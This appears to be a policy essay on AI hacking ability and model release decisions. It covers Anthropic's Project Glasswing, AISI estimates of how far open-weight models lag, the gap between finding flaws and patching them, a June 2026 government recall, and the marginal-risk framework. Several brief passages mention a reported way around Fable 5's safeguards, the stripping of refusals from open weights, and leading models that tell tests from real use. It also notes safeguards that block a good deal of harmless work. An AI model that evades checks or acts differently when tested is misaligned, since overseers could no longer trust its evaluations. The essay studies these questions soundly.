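Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities, and to test their defenses by attacking them.

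Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic was to report publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic did not intend to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped to sell equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first.

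On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

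A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The stronger Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing participants, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 could answer it instead. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, so it seems to have accepted blocking a good deal of harmless work along with dangerous work.

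### How long the head start lasted

The first open-weight model with comparable hacking ability was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published on August 28. That was 143 days after Anthropic's announcement, though some defenders had less time than that.

| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model | Time before GLM-5.3's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial participants | By April 7, some of them several weeks earlier | About 143 days or more |
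| About 150 further organizations | June 2 at the earliest | At most 87 days |
| Most others | None, only Fable 5 with its safeguards | None |

Attackers did not necessarily have to wait for open weights, because another company could sell a similar hosted model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by the end of April, about three weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 3.

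The comparison made the lead look smaller than it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some tests had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing participants received, and that others were so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the best models. On Epoch AI's combined index, the version released to participants was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so it was less of a problem for defenders than an equally capable open-weight model would have been.

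In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai came close in less than three.

### How AISI measures the gap

The 143-day figure comes from a single case. To estimate how far open-weight models usually trail hosted ones, AISI gives both the same hacking tasks. For each open-weight model, it looks for the earlier hosted model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases.

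The tasks come in two kinds. The first is a set of 70 short problems that each test a specific skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest are meant for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest for experts with more than ten years of it. A model gets five attempts at each problem.

The second kind is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The main one involves 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, and AISI compares the average number of steps the models complete.

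| Open-weight model | Type of test | Comparable hosted model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short problems | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short problems | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

In July 2026 AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The estimate applies to the best open-weight model at the time. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model released seven months earlier, which was not a leader in hacking even then.

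AISI is more confident in its results on the short problems because it has many of them and only a few networks. When a model gets stuck in a network, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The July estimate was also based on past progress. GLM-5.2 had caught up with hosted models from before the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump.

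A test that month suggested they might take a while. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the network's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It was better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, but none of its exploits let it run arbitrary code. The leading models achieved this in about 20 of 41 tasks.

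### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed most of this distance. The company released it as a hosted model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. The open weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, which was released in June, and AISI concluded that the time gap was broadly unchanged.

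Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 completed it in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither got through the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten. There were too few attempts to conclude that Kimi is the better model, but the two are clearly in the same range.

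According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. The test therefore compared the models' capabilities, and an attacker with an ordinary Mythos 5 account would have had a harder time. Kimi ran as Moonshot had released it and refused nothing. A successful attack cost about $42.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. AISI's results don't show how capable the model would have been without the cut, but it evidently kept a great deal of hacking skill, as one would expect from the research on filtered training data.

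Even if open-weight models always trail by five months, the abilities defenders have those five months to prepare for will keep getting more dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best hosted models in 2027. As in AISI's earlier tests, though, nobody was defending the simulated networks.

### Finding flaws much faster than fixing them

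A head start helps defenders only if they fix vulnerabilities in the meantime. That means finding a vulnerability, confirming it is real, reporting it to the software's maintainers, writing a patch and getting users to install it. Mythos Preview made the first step much faster.

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, most of them in the partners' own software. In an update that month, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times as many fixes as usual in a release.

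Fixes came more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the company had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed time to write the fixes.

The situation in November was similar, although people disagree about how to count. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck follows the public ledger in which Anthropic records its open-source findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity counted 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

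Those 217 should not be compared with the 10,000 from May, because the ledger leaves out what companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that 217 is too low even for open source. Anthropic separately counts 629 findings for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered its report. An earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gives the same figure for September, so the trend can be compared under both methods.

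| Open-source findings | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings, most of them unchecked | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |
| Repaired, by Anthropic's wider count | 421 | 629 | 208 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes the figure of 15. The increase of 208 is probably more accurate, but still small. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by November, and at 208 repairs every eight weeks, the maintainers would need more than three years to address the rest.

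Some of those reports don't require a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or made public, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. False and exaggerated reports use up maintainers' time, which is the scarcest resource in the process.

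Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real is based only on the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about a sixth of the total, and it counts duplicates as real. By November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Some vulnerabilities go unreported for so long that somebody else finds them first.

Models can also write some of the repairs. Companies using another Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six complex vulnerabilities and found that the models rarely succeeded completely. They often blocked one way of attacking the flaw and left others open, or changed how the program behaved. Results are probably better for ordinary bugs, but a skilled engineer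 still has to check the repairs to hard ones.

### Getting repairs installed in time

A patch doesn't protect anyone until people install it. Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's.

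If a maintainer needs 14 days to write a repair and a typical organization needs 90 days to install it, the two steps take 104 of the 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Only vulnerabilities reported to the maintainer in the first 39 days, by May 16, would have been fixed on a typical organization's computers when the weights came out. By May 22, Anthropic had reported only 530 of the nearly 3,900 serious open-source vulnerabilities that it expected to confirm from its scans up to then.

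This calculation is rough, and it is far too pessimistic for some software, such as a browser that updates itself, which may need only days. But the two-week average can cover only patched flaws, and most of the flaws reported in May were still unpatched.

Publishing a patch can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed. An organization that takes three months to install a patch may be in more danger than if nobody had found the vulnerability. The head start therefore probably made someone with an up-to-date browser safer, but it may not yet have helped a water company running old open-source software.

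### Was the danger overstated?

Garrity suspects that Project Glasswing was partly an overhyped marketing campaign. Anthropic benefits when people think its models are very powerful. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has commercial interests too.

One of his arguments is that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities that he could attribute to Anthropic. This is weak evidence of how dangerous Mythos Preview would have been in an attacker's hands. Defenders found these vulnerabilities and often repaired them before publishing the details, so one would hope that attackers made little use of them. The count also doesn't measure the model's skill at building exploits, which a criminal could use on flaws that other people had found.

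Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence is much less clear for finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organizations published in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also hugely increased spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor vulnerability.

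So Anthropic's claims about exploits were well supported, but it probably exaggerated how new the model's ability to find flaws was. This weakens the case for Project Glasswing less than it may seem to, because the exploits were still a good reason to withhold the model. If defenders could have found most of the flaws with models already on sale, those whom Anthropic left out also lost less than its announcement implied.

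### Who gets protected, and who decides

Most of the named partners are among the richest companies in the world, and some sell security products. They got a valuable tool for free, while small hospitals and local software firms were not given access.

Starting with large companies makes sense because their repairs also protect smaller organizations. When Microsoft repairs Windows, for example, it also protects small hospitals that install the update. Anthropic estimated that for most of the organizations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving the model to 200 such organizations protects far more people than giving it to 200 randomly chosen ones, and 200 users are easier to monitor than 200,000.

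This reply doesn't cover software that only small organizations use, such as a clinic's own booking system, and it doesn't help much with open source. SecurityPal (2026) notes that the same discoveries led to fast repairs at large companies but very few among volunteers. Anthropic gave $100 million in credits and only $4 million in donations, even though volunteers had plenty of bug reports and too few people to write repairs. Spending more of the money on maintainers would probably have made the head start more useful.

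On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded program with three levels of access, and any security team can apply. But by then, GLM-5.3 had been public for more than five weeks.

It is also odd for a private company to decide which hospitals, banks and countries get protection first. Anthropic is unelected, and organizations it turned down had no obvious place to appeal. The company partly agrees, since it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work. But no such body existed, and Anthropic had to do something with the model. Releasing it to everyone would also have been a private company's decision, and much harder to reverse. Willison (2026) accepted the restriction on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

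### Could restricted access leak?

Giving 200 organizations access may let far more than 200 people use the model. Each organization may have dozens of employees who use it, along with contractors and stored access keys that somebody could steal, as has already happened to one of Anthropic's customers.

The risk grows quickly with the number of participants. If each organization had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider gain access, the chance of at least one case would be about 39% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200. The 1% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why Anthropic set security requirements for new members and why planners of a restricted release should assume that an outsider will gain access.

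Anthropic could still cut off outsiders who got in this way. A theft of the weights would be much worse, because Anthropic, like Z.ai, would then be unable to cut off people running their own copies of the model.

The findings could also leak. An attacker who had a list of thousands of unrepaired vulnerabilities would not need to use a model. For unrepaired flaws, Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. But Anthropic, its partners and the maintainers still have to store the details, and they have to keep them secret for longer when repairs are slow.

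### The recall of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone that same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

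The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. 9to5Mac reports that Amazon engineers had found it. According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

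If that account is right, the recall did little to improve security, because anyone who wanted this kind of help could get it elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge it.

The models returned in stages. Anthropic announced on June 27 that some US organizations could use Mythos 5 again. According to MeriTalk, the government lifted the controls on June 30 after talks about measures against misuse. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 was still limited to US organizations, so foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for it. Those members presumably still had Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

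The order showed that a hosted model can be recalled within hours, even from an enormous number of users. A recall can also interrupt defenders in the middle of their work, and a government can order one even when its reasons are weak.

Even a complete recall doesn't undo what users did beforehand. Anyone who built a working exploit with Fable 5 on June 11 still had it on June 13. But Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could at least search for others who used the same trick.

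## The marginal-risk test for release decisions

Z.ai and Anthropic both had to judge how much harm people would do with a new model beyond what they could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a standard way to make this judgment. The 25 researchers thought that studies of open-weight models too often described something harmful a model could do without checking whether people could already do it without the model. For example, the accurate information a chatbot gives about a dangerous virus may already be on Wikipedia.

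Some of the researchers worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta. Their affiliations are relevant because the test puts pressure on people who warn about open models to produce evidence. But the researchers' own examples show that the test doesn't always favor openness.

### Six steps, with spam as the example

An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps. The right-hand column applies them to a new open-weight text model that spammers might use.

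| Step | What the analyst has to work out | Answer for spam |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Spammers with little money who want thousands of differently worded emails |
| Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open-weight models | A lot, since spam made money long before language models |
| Existing defenses | What already limits the harm | Spam filters, account bans by email companies, banks' checks on payments |
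| Evidence of added risk | What gets worse because of the model | Rewording becomes very cheap, but successful phishing breaches have not measurably risen |
| Ease of new defenses | How well people could respond | Fairly well, because models are also good at recognizing phishing |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to be true for the answer to hold | Criminals remain satisfied with generic messages, and filters keep up |

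The added risk from one more such model looks small, mainly because spammers already have plenty of others. This answer is weakest in the row on existing defenses. Kapoor and colleagues mention email filters as a defense that works against phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. But the filter in the German university's phishing experiment missed nearly every email, so an analyst should check that a defense works before relying on it.

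Marginal risk also depends on what a release is compared with. Suppose spam costs people $100 million a year without language models, $110 million when hosted models are available, and $112 million when an open-weight model is available too. The two kinds of model together add $12 million, but publishing the weights adds only $2 million. A developer choosing between hosting a model and publishing its weights needs the $2 million figure. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend comparing open-weight models with hosted ones, and warn against assuming that a hosted model's safeguards work.

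Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found that only one covered them all. A 2023 study of phishing, for example, described the attackers clearly but hardly examined how well existing email protections worked. They consider such studies insufficient to show that open models add risk, but not wrong. An incomplete study doesn't show that the added risk is small either, so the release decision depends heavily on who has to prove their case.

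### Two cases with different answers

Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that open-weight models added little to the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools for such searches, and defenders could use the models too. The researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open-weight model. They also doubted that the provider of a hosted model could reliably tell attackers from defenders.

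That judgment is now out of date. GLM-5.3 has built working exploits for Firefox, and a Chinese-linked espionage group has used a DeepSeek model in break-ins. But the researchers wrote down their assumptions, so we can see what changed. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically. Defenders did get Mythos Preview first, but open-source maintainers could not repair flaws nearly as fast as the model found them.

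Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight models add considerably to the risk of sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques, but open-weight models let people fine-tune a model on one particular person and share it with others who had no skill. Because many image models run on a laptop or even a phone, the researchers thought it was no longer feasible to stop the models from spreading. They thought it was both feasible and justified to crack down on models made specifically for such images. The Oxford researchers later counted 14.9 million downloads of celebrity variants, which supports both judgments.

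Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the test as a complete rule for release decisions. It leaves out the benefits of publishing a model and what people lose if the developer doesn't. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. And even if an analyst finds that social networks are the best place to stop fake images, the networks may not act.

### How NTIA used the idea

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications policy, collected 332 public comments and delivered the report in July 2024. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

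- It is greater when the weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition reflects the fact that a restriction works best on models nobody has published yet.

NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. For each risk, officials would choose an indicator, set a threshold and prepare possible responses, including limits on access. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

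Biden's order concerned models with at least tens of billions of weights, and NTIA's report put models with fewer than 10 billion outside its formal scope. This was an important gap because it excluded GPT-J and many image generators, and image generators have caused some of the best-documented harm. NTIA recognized the problem, noting that people can make a deepfake video on a personal computer and that a Meta model with 8 billion weights had outperformed an older one with 70 billion on several tests.

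The Trump administration revoked Biden's order on its first day in office (Lewis Brisbois, 2026). In 2024, NTIA expected open-weight models to match the leading hosted ones within "months or years" and thought that AI might only continue existing trends in cybersecurity. By July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading hosted ones in hacking ability by four to seven months.

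The government's CAISI now does some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted, testing open-weight models and estimating how far they trail the leading models. But the thresholds and responses are still missing. According to Zhang, governments recognize restricting an open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

### Evidence that arrives after the decision

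The fourth step of the test requires evidence of added risk, but there is usually little before a release because people study models that are already out. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models, which is too late for open weights.

Defenders of the test can reply that hosted models provide indirect evidence, because they show what open-weight models will probably be able to do some months later. NTIA recommended testing hosted models for this reason and called the interval the "policymaking runway." After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the runway lasted 143 days. NTIA's own report came out about nine months after Biden's order. A government that starts to study a danger when the hosted model appears will therefore probably finish after the open-weight model is out, so it has to agree on thresholds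 and responses in advance.

Developers can also test the model itself, as OpenAI did with its worst-case version of gpt-oss. Such tests can reveal a danger but are much worse at ruling one out. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues write that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good results harder to trust.

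Indirect evidence works best for abilities that testers can measure, such as building exploits, and works badly for uses that nobody has thought of and for misuse that depends on price and convenience. A developer will often have to decide whether to publish without good evidence, and the test has no rule for that case.

### Small additions and a moving baseline

OpenAI's researchers warned that many releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk. Tse and colleagues share this concern and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. NTIA's third condition makes the problem worse, because each release that gets through raises the baseline against which officials judge the next one.

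One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. Suppose experts agree that open-weight models may score at most 10 points above the January 2026 level on some test of dangerous ability, and each new model scores three points higher than the last. The first three releases score 3, 6 and 9 points above the baseline and pass. The fourth would score 12 and fail, although it adds no more than the others did. Its developer may find this unfair, but keeping the total below a limit requires refusing someone. The limit has no effect if one developer publishes a 12-point model anyway.

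A developer's result can also depend on what a competitor does. GLM-5.3 was a large step beyond other open-weight models at building exploits when Z.ai published it in August 2026. An equally capable model published after Kimi K3.1 Pro in November would have added very little risk, even though people could have done the same things with it. If two companies each expect the other to publish, both can conclude that their own release makes no difference.

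Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that researchers should entirely disregard whether others will publish anyway. They should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than what their own publication would add. If every laboratory publishes because it expects others to, that expectation will prove correct.

This is good advice for regulators and for groups of companies that can agree on a standard. It is less convincing for a single developer whose competitor really is about to publish. If the developer withholds its model, users lose its benefits and attackers get the competitor's model instead.

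If a competitor needs three more months to release a similar model, publishing now gives attackers the capability three months earlier and gives defenders three months less to prepare. So a developer shouldn't count the added harm as zero because somebody else will probably publish later. It should estimate when that will happen and count the harm until then. It should also compare the model with a fixed baseline, so that others can see the total change across a series of small steps.

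### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Even if a model greatly increases what people can do, it may be harmless on balance if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about this balance after the dispute over GPT-2. Several researchers had justified publishing similar text generators with arguments from computer security, where people disclose software flaws so that someone will fix them.

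Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing flaws often works for software. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers less protection.

In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only simple remedy was to replace the locks in each building. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have been worse still, because studying a centrifuge's design doesn't help a country build better bunkers.

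Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits the way people normally deal with each other. By 2019, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software might detect the fake, but somebody would have to monitor phone calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases. They weigh only security, so other benefits could still justify publication.

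The later cases largely support this. The release of VibeVoice gave fraudsters a cheap way to synthesize speech and gave potential victims almost nothing to protect themselves with. Stable Diffusion likewise gave almost no protection to the women depicted in fake nude images. Language models do help defenders against phishing, since a model can check every incoming email, but defenders can use a hosted model for this.

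GLM-5.3 is the hardest case to judge. Defenders can use it to search their own code, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that an open-weight model may help when hosted ones refuse. But the argument for disclosure depends on organizations making repairs quickly, and many don't.

The balance also depends on who the attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe expect published research to be most useful to people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to produce it themselves. They call this range the "Goldilocks zone." Publishing a model's weights widens the range considerably, because it also helps people who have the skill but not the money to train a model. An easy-to-use tool widens it further, to people with little skill.

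Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX suggests that the upper limit is less firm than this theory implies, since publication saves even capable attackers time.

### An example of why irreversibility matters

A release decision depends on how much harm the release would add and whether the developer could stop that harm if its estimate turned out to be wrong.

A developer is deciding whether to release a model's weights openly or host the model, and considers the next five months. Open release brings benefits worth 10 a month. Hosting brings 7, because some people need to run or change the model themselves. Either way, the model normally adds harm worth 1 a month. But there is a probability *p* that the developer has misjudged the model and the harm is 100 a month. The developer finds out after one month. It can then withdraw a hosted model, which ends both the harm and the benefits, but it can't withdraw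 open weights.

| | Open release | Hosted release |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate was right | 5 × (10 − 1) = 45 | 5 × (7 − 1) = 30 |
| The estimate was wrong | 5 × (10 − 100) = −450 | 7 − 100 = −93 |
| Average at *p* = 20% | 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 450 = −54 | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 93 = +5.4 |

If the developer's estimate has a probability *p* of being wrong, the average net benefit is 45 − 495*p* for open release and 30 − 123*p* for hosting. Open release is better, by 45 to 30, if the developer is certain of its estimate. Hosting becomes the better choice when *p* exceeds about 4%, and open release does more harm than good above about 9%. At 20%, open release does serious harm on average, while hosting still does a little good.

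Between 4% and 9%, a developer who only checks whether the benefits of open release exceed its harms would publish, even though hosting has a higher average value. At 5%, for example, the average value is about 20 for open release and about 24 for hosting.

A developer can also host the model for a month and publish it if nothing bad happens. If the estimate was right, this yields 6 in the first month and 9 in each of the other four, a total of 42. If it was wrong, the result is −93, the same as for hosting throughout. The best argument for this kind of staged release is that it averages 15 at *p* = 20%, more than either of the other options, and is better than publishing immediately whenever *p* exceeds about 0.8%.

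A month-long hosted trial before an open release helps only if the misuse appears within that month. Criminals ignored GPT-J for most of two years, so a trial would have missed their misuse of it. A hosted trial also shows only how people misuse a model with its safeguards in place, and after an open release they can remove its refusals.

The example leaves out several other things, and they point in different directions:

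- Safeguards would probably make a bad model less harmful when it is hosted, which favors hosting.
- Attackers who lose a hosted model can switch to another one, so withdrawing it may prevent much less harm than the example assumes.
- Defenders adapt, so the harm from a bad open-weight model might fall after the first month.
- A provider may be slow to notice misuse or unwilling to act on it, as X was when users first misused Grok.

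The choice of five months makes little difference. Over a year, with everything else unchanged, the threshold at which hosting becomes better falls only from 4% to about 3.5%, because the benefits of open release grow along with the possible harm.

A more serious limitation is that nobody can measure *p* this precisely. Experts who study a model for weeks may disagree on whether the chance of a bad surprise is 2% or 10%, and the best choice depends on which is right. The example also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. Cheaper software for somebody else does not compensate a girl whose classmates make fake nude images of her. So developers can't use these numbers to decide a real release, but the example shows that a small chance of a very bad outcome can outweigh a clear everyday advantage when nobody can undo the decision.

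### Profiles of likely attackers

The first step of the marginal-risk test is to name the threat, and developers often do this vaguely. They may write that a model could help "novices" without specifying how much money, time or training the novices have. Two evaluators can then test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the attacker they had in mind.

In June 2026 Zhang proposed describing attackers by six attributes before testing begins:

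- technical skill
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
- organization
- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- time available

Zhang compares this to medical trials, where researchers write down how they will analyze the data before they see it. Doing the same would keep a developer from deciding after a bad result that the attacker in the test was unrealistic.

Epoch AI's staff wanted their Firefox experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but it cost far more than such a hacker could have paid. An attacker profile with a spending limit of, say, $5,000 would have exposed the mismatch at the start.

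Zhang covers only cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the proposal would need more work before anyone could apply it to fraud or fake nudes. A profile also leaves out how many such attackers exist, which matters at least as much as what one of them could do.

### Green, yellow and red releases

Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, propose judging a release by considering together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. An open-weight model reaches more settings and more malicious actors than a hosted one, so it should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability. Developers should also judge it by what someone could make it do through fine-tuning.

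The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it should choose a more limited option, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while continuing to evaluate it. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a model turns out after publication to belong in the red zone, only the people and organizations around it can still respond, for example by strengthening defenses.

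The yellow zone is the most useful part of the proposal because it shows developers that they have more than two options. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example, since Z.ai gave security partners access before it published the weights. But their standard for the green zone requires the remaining risk to be acceptable even after someone modifies the model to remove its refusals, and Z.ai's two-week delay could do little to reduce that risk.

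The framework also ties the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best hosted ones. Models well below that level need only light measures. This saves effort, but it brings back the moving baseline, because the best hosted models keep improving. A model that required intensive testing in 2026 could count as well below the frontier in 2028, even if its abilities had not changed. Developers also weigh the four factors by overall judgment rather than by a formula, so one that wants to publish has wide latitude to rate its model green.

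### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats some open models more leniently than other models. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues described open models as partially exempt. Zhang notes that the Act imposes documentation and transparency duties. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

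The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the exemption then no longer applies. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties don't forbid publishing the weights, but the duty to reduce risks after release is much harder to fulfill when the developer can't see who is using the model.

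The United States asks less of developers who release open-weight models than of those who host their models. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and it expressly states that it creates no licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The government can then examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

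The White House showed companies the detailed framework on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not check these accounts against the text.

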